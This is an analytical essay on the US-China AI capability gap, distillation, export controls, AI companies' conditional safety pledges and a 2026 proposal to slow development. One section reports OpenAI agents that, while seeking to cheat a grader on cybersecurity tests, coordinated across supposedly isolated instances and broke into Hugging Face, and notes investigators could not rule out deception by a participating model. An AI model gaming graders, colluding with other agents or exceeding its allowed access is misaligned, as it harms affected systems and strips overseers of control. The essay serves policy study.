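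## Chinese AI models and how long an American lead lasts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such model four months earlier. DeepSeek put the training cost at about $6 million, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The $6 million figure was misleading because it covered only the final training run of the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out salaries and experiments. But R1 came close to the best American models, and anyone could download it for free. This is evidence against the idea that capability gains stay with whoever makes them.

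### Measuring the gap in months

When researchers express the gap in months, they usually measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American score. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast.

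Both calculations need a single score for each model. The research group Epoch AI produces one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by assuming that every model has one underlying ability, *θ* (theta), and that every test has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the test is then

1/[1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))]

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a steeper slope means the test separates similar models more sharply. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results. On this index, every leading model from 2023 to 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

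The Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, one released in early February and the other in early March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

Other organisations have made their own measurements. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the American government. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, looked only at the cybersecurity abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of which are Chinese.

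| Date | Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model at the time | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's general tests | About 8 |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
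| October 2026 | Best open-weight model | Epoch's cybersecurity scores, reported by Mantell and Stewart | 6–7 |

Kimi K3 prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July. It had fallen to ninth by September, after new American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

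The gap has probably grown since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November. Moonshot's models had been gaining about 14 points a year. At that rate, starting from Kimi K3's score, Moonshot would reach 174 in November 2027, a year after Anthropic. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to nine months. Ahmed also reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another ranking, while Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

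Individual companies hold a lead for even less time than the United States does. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models close to zero. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure came from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1.

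A small percentage gap in scores can still represent a lead of many months, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100 bunch together near the top. On LiveBench, the DeepSeek model lost about 14 percent more points than Anthropic's did. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at these. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the British and American testing institutes (2026) also found it much worse at hacking than the latest leading models. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which may be why *How far behind are open models?* found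 open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Comparing release dates understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the usual estimate of six or seven, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A reasonable estimate is a lead of six to nine months in general ability, and less in everyday coding.

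### How capabilities spread

A gap of a few months is surprisingly small, given that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. These developers can read papers, hire people, wait for prices to fall and avoid approaches that have already failed.

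Knowing that something is possible helps developers who are behind a great deal. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and that several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Waiting also saves money, because leading developers pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks that sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

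When a company releases a model's weights, others can use the finished model immediately. Models spread this way mostly from China to other countries, because most Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. An American company, for example, can build on Kimi K3 as easily as a Chinese one can.

Less AI knowledge reaches China through departing staff than popular accounts suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Some AI secrets are also stolen, though the total effect is unknown. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China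 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that has only a customer's access to the teacher can do it in four steps:

1. It chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and writes a very large number of tasks that call for it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, with any reasoning and actions it can see.
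3. It discards the bad answers. With code, a program can do this automatically by running tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers word by word, so the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.

A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. A customer sees only the word the teacher chose, and so needs more examples. The customer can instead ask the teacher to grade the student's answers, as a reward model does in RLHF. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that distillation can help at several stages of training.

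A distilled model learns only the behavior that the training tasks elicit from the teacher model. A developer that asks the teacher only for code can copy much of its coding skill without copying its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation may therefore spread capabilities more readily than it spreads safety.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, about 13 million of them to MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents. In September it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But customers can still see what a coding agent does, because many of its actions run on their own computers. Chinese resellers also offer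 access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated from past trends that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of that, 6.5 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead, and distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times the computing power would. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models.

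Some researchers think distillation has a smaller effect. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, and others say distillation may have helped Chinese companies early on but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the impact of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February is very mixed, and much distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

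### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the campaigns had run since at least late 2024 and used networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk requests and prompts designed to expose hidden reasoning in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

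China called the allegations groundless and credited its progress to self-reliance. It also said distillation is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts. Some legal specialists doubt that distillation by itself is theft, because a model's output probably isn't intellectual property in the way a book is. American companies could sue over broken terms of service, but they would struggle to gather proof when the buyer used foreign middlemen.

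If the agencies are right, American companies have been paying for part of their rivals' research. But China's six leading AI companies together still earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A company can therefore earn money from a capability gain even if it leaks to rivals within months, which is why companies keep investing.

### Chips and data centres

Computing power can't be copied by training on a rival model's output. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, which has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts. In a comparison published on 6 November, Epoch estimated that the site had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus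 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Electricity explains little of that difference. Epoch AI had put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September, so Horinger has about 18 percent of its power but 7 percent of its computing capacity. Huawei's chips do much less computing per megawatt, and Huawei makes far fewer of them. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which makes its total computing output about 200 times Huawei's in 2026. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so its total output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

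American export controls preserve part of this advantage. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, the higher price sets those companies back about two months. They also spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. On these figures, lower spending accounts for more of the gap than higher prices, though the controls may also have reduced spending by limiting which chips Chinese companies could buy.

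The controls also have gaps. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Legal sales could matter more. The CFR, an American foreign policy institute, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

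Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. He argues that Chinese researchers' skill in adapting models to domestic chips makes the controls less useful. But efficient methods also spread to American companies, which have more chips to run them on.

### The case that a short lead is decisive

A seven-month lead would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose two countries advance at the same speed, one of them seven months behind, and the leader builds a system that triples its speed. Over the next seven months, the leader makes 21 months of progress at the old rate. The follower then builds an equivalent system and speeds up too. It is still seven months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled. If each new system increases speed further, that gap keeps growing.

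Anthropic makes this kind of argument in an essay on AI leadership in 2028. It thinks that action is urgent because AI increasingly helps train new models, and that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures. The lower end of its range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones.

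Some evidence suggests that a lead of a few months already matters. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks more than three times as long as its rival can. In cybersecurity, a state that finds flaws first can repair its own systems and attack those of others.

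A model from a trailing country can still be dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. The leading country keeps its defensive advantage only if its companies and agencies install patches quickly.

None of this shows that a lead in AI could disable a rival's army or nuclear deterrent. That part of the case relies on extrapolation to systems that don't yet exist.

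### The case that it is not

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. A nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still threaten retaliation, and a state whose AI system designs a better weapon in a day still needs factories to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, so it may have less expected benefit and do more harm than its advocates suppose.

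The early nuclear age gives their doubt some support. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but that four-year monopoly did not enable it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. However, the United States had few bombs for most of those years, and a bomb can't help design its successor. If AI sped up research enough, seven months might bring more change than those four years did. So the disagreement is mainly about how fast AI can improve itself and how quickly those improvements can affect the world outside computers.

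Jeffrey Ding, who also studied the sharing of nuclear locks, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had outstanding scientific laboratories, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by using machine tools across many industries, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

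If Ding is right, a lead of some months at the frontier matters little, because adoption takes decades. But his argument rests on only a few cases, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines. AI systems that could do skilled work without workers having to be retrained might spread much faster.

Ding's argument doesn't necessarily favour China either. In separate work he found that China was weaker at spreading new technology than at producing it. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many each week.

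### What each side says it is racing for

American leaders talk openly about winning. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

Chinese plans put more weight on using AI. The China researcher Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that the national plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. The 2017 plan also aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing cares about leadership too. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should rely on itself in AI and direct the technology's development towards applications.

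DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. The evidence suggests that the Chinese state is mainly pursuing AI adoption, while a few Chinese companies pursue superintelligence with limited computing power. The state's priorities could change if officials came to believe that superintelligence was close.

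Governments act on the advantage they expect from a lead, whether or not they would get it. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, both states are more willing to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage. Officials who think second place means permanent defeat will be slow to pause even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right.

Better measurements of Chinese models may not ease Americans' fear of losing. Qian argues that this fear persists even though tests consistently put Chinese models behind, because people also see China's electricity, data and engineers as signs that it is about to catch up. People in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them could say clearly how large it would have to be.

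## Company safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

AI companies now lead for only a few months at a time, so a company that delays a model to make it safer can easily fall behind. Several companies have still published rules for when they would delay, but these rules have come to depend more openly on what competitors do.

### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without people. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" if models advanced faster than the safeguards.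 It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

This promise did not depend on what rivals did. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify its own. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British proposals for similar policies, described the company's rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting".

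By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

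In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to account for what rivals do. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy no longer includes the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do.

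Anthropic's main reason for tying its safety pledges to what rivals do is a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons as well:

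- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
- Governments have given priority to competitiveness and growth over safety.
- The strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. RAND has described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

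Anthropic met the level 3 standard on its own in May 2025, at reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it could have become very expensive.

### Would a pause by one company make things worse?

Anthropic's argument depends on how its rivals would respond if it dropped out. Suppose four developers are equally likely to build the first very dangerous system. One is careful and has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, while each of the others has a 15 percent chance. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If the careful developer drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 15 percent, as Anthropic fears. But if the others then feel less pressure and take enough extra care to bring their risk below 12.5 percent, the overall risk is lower than if the careful developer had stayed.

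In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slower. Anthropic's 2023 promise was the closest any of these companies came to such a commitment, but it was not very credible because Anthropic could rewrite the policy with its board's approval. The model therefore implies that a promise harder to withdraw, perhaps one backed by a contract or a law, would be more likely to slow rivals.

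### Five pledges as conditional strategies

OpenAI added its own condition in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* sets limits on this. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

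OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a model's ordinary safeguards are enough, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore influence the decision, and OpenAI would not have to announce it as a change to its requirements.

Google DeepMind calls the safety of advanced AI a "global public good". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether organisations "across the field adopt similar protocols". The same passage in the 2026 version no longer includes that warning, but still states that some safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection.

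The table puts the pledges in the form of strategies.

| Pledge | Starting point | What rivals can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | A careless rival may lead Anthropic to lower its requirements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only with sufficient safeguards | A careless rival may lead OpenAI to lower its requirements, but not to the rival's level |
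| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Follow its recommended protocols | Adoption may depend on whether others follow similar ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keep existing protections, with no general promise to pause | Anthropic must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful |

The difference between OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's latest one matters most when the companies don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are far behind, so it is free to continue when it is unsure. It concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

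The starting point also determines whether companies with conditional pledges can become careful at all. Companies that begin by holding back, and pledge to continue unless their rivals stop, have no reason to stop. But if each company pledges to hold back only once all the others do, and none has begun, they can all keep their word and race indefinitely. Six companies have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, who could help by giving each company evidence about the others.

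### When one defection undoes the rest

A safety pledge that binds a company only while all its rivals keep their safeguards is less likely to hold as the number of companies grows. Suppose each of five companies has a 5 percent chance of abandoning its safeguards for reasons of its own. If a single defection releases all the others, the chance that the pledges hold is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. With ten companies, it is 60 percent. If the pledges of the five companies lapsed only after a second defection, the chance would be 98 percent.

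Whether companies should keep their safety pledges when a rival breaks its own depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the least protected model, so once one capable model has no safeguards, safeguards on the others achieve much less. Loss of control is different if each system poses a separate risk. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 1 percent chance of escaping control and a careless developer's system has a 5 percent chance. If one developer out of five is careless, the chance that at least one system escapes is about 9 percent. If the other four respond by becoming careless too, the chance rises to about 23 percent.

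Google DeepMind partly follows this distinction. When deciding whether to release a model that someone could misuse, it considers whether equally capable models are already available with few safeguards. It doesn't list this consideration for models that could automate AI research or escape human control. For protection against theft, however, it may accept security that matches that of similar models, whatever the danger.

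OpenAI's clause also covers AI that can improve itself, where the argument that a company adds little to the risk is weaker. The clause's requirement not to increase the overall risk should prevent most of the harm in my example of five developers, if OpenAI applies it strictly. But four companies could each judge their own contribution too small to matter and still add a lot of risk together.

Conditional pledges can also deter carelessness. A company has less reason to skip safeguards to save time if it expects its rivals to respond by skipping theirs. The same threat sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in both cases it depends on rivals quickly noticing when someone stops cooperating.

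### The race to the top

Anthropic also hoped that competition could improve safety. In a "race to the top", a careful company sets an example, customers and the public reward it, and its rivals copy it to keep up. Governments may then turn the common practice into law. The 2026 policy includes a small version of this idea. If a competitor develops a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

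The best evidence for this theory is how quickly the documents spread. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, according to the version list on its *Frontier Safety* page. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

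Other companies might have written safety policies like Anthropic's even without its example. Anthropic's 2023 policy drew on a scheme that Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were already developing, and the British government was recommending something similar.

Copying a safeguard is stronger evidence than copying a document. Anthropic reports that some competitors now use filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Most customers gain nothing from these filters, which may also block harmless questions, so sales alone don't explain why companies adopted them. They may have done so for fear of a scandal or a lawsuit.

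Customers have reasons to pay for reliability. The accounting firm KPMG has agreed to make Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees, and software that makes up figures would be a serious problem for a firm that checks other companies' accounts. But the deal doesn't show whether KPMG chose Claude for its safety, its ability or its price. It is also weak evidence that customers would pay to reduce the catastrophic risks that the pledges cover, since those fall mainly on people other than the customers.

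The strongest evidence against the theory is that the least demanding parts of the pledges also spread. By May 2025, all three companies had reserved the right to do less if others did less. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and of the company's decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation. OpenAI replied, in effect, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions.

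Anthropic had also loosened smaller promises before 2026. In October 2024 it raised the longest interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval forced staff to rush. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before reaching the one below. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but the changes mostly made the policy easier to keep.

Experts outside the companies doubt that competition makes AI safer under present practices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025, when most leading companies already had frameworks. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at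 16.6 percent if nobody took further measures. With practical measures, their estimate fell to 10 percent or less, while five other risks stayed above that level. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that the experts saw competition as more manageable than several other risks.

### What still restrains Anthropic

In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording in the new policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments don't require it. But any company is free to pause, so rivals and governments can't rely much on either statement.

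The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals' behavior as an excuse. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and admit when those risks are high, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead depends in large part on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the total risk, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve it. These rules expose the reasoning to criticism but don't stop the company from going ahead.

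If the public punishes a company for withdrawing a promise, later promises become more credible, and a race to the top depends on credible promises. But Anthropic had promised more than its rivals, and a company that expects criticism for retreating may promise less from the start.

### Is China the rival in these pledges?

The clauses about rivals refer to "competitors" or other developers, and none names China. The closest competitors are American, and Chinese companies are further behind. The policies mention foreign states mainly because they might steal a model, not as competitors whose progress would justify lower safeguards.

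Anthropic cites China when it asks the government for help, as it did when arguing for tighter export controls. China also affects safety pledges indirectly, because a government worried about losing to China is less likely to pass safety laws that would bind a company's American rivals.

Two of Anthropic's commitments apply only to a model that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. The first requires Anthropic to delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while no competitor is close to building one. A three-month lead would therefore require a delay of three months at most. The second applies if every competitor that has such a model, or will have one soon, is demonstrably careful. Careful behaviour by a few American companies could be enough if "soon" means three months, but if it means a year, a single careless Chinese developer could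 release Anthropic from the commitment.

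## The 2026 proposal that AI companies slow down together

A company that fears losing ground by slowing down alone can ask its rivals to slow down too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so publicly in September 2026. He called this "pacing", or slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Two economic models from the same autumn help judge whether companies would keep to such an arrangement and how much danger it would remove.

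### From a break-in to an accord

The proposal came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tests, some of them impossible, and the attack grew out of their search for ways to cheat the automatic grader, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

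The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The investigators relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had deceived them. Companies that agreed to slow down would need much better ways to check on each other.

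According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a July open letter signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023, he thought, a pause would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. With today's models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

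1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

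OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal and said his company would also let evaluators in. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports that he had just told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities from the public would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing.

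On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method.

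In December the companies agreed that, by the 31st, each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

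### Did the break-in slow the race?

Tan predicted that a limited disaster would not make rivals cooperate unless it led to measures such as liability or a shared prize. The first five months fit that prediction fairly well. The accord contains neither measure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In November, two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

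OpenAI said it had slowed some research while it improved its security, though nobody outside the company has measured the slowdown. The heads of the leading companies now say publicly that development should slow. A member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on AI oversight described the incident as a possible catalyst for legislation. If Congress passed binding limits, the incident would have helped slow the race through new rules, which Tan's prediction allows for.

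The incident is also a weak test of the prediction, because it hurt nobody and caused little economic damage. A disaster that killed people might provoke a much stronger response. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

### When two companies would choose to pace

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a risk of disaster that depends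 on the size of the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company's profit grows at rate *α* (alpha) for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* (beta) for each unit of its rival's. If both advance together, profits grow at *α* − *β*, which is positive.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant *λ* (lambda) whenever the leader is above the threshold. Suppose the companies start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β* but may end at any moment. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but without danger. With a discount rate of *r*, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of today's annual profit, is

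- both race: 1/[*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)]
- both pace: 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate then cancels, leaving

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

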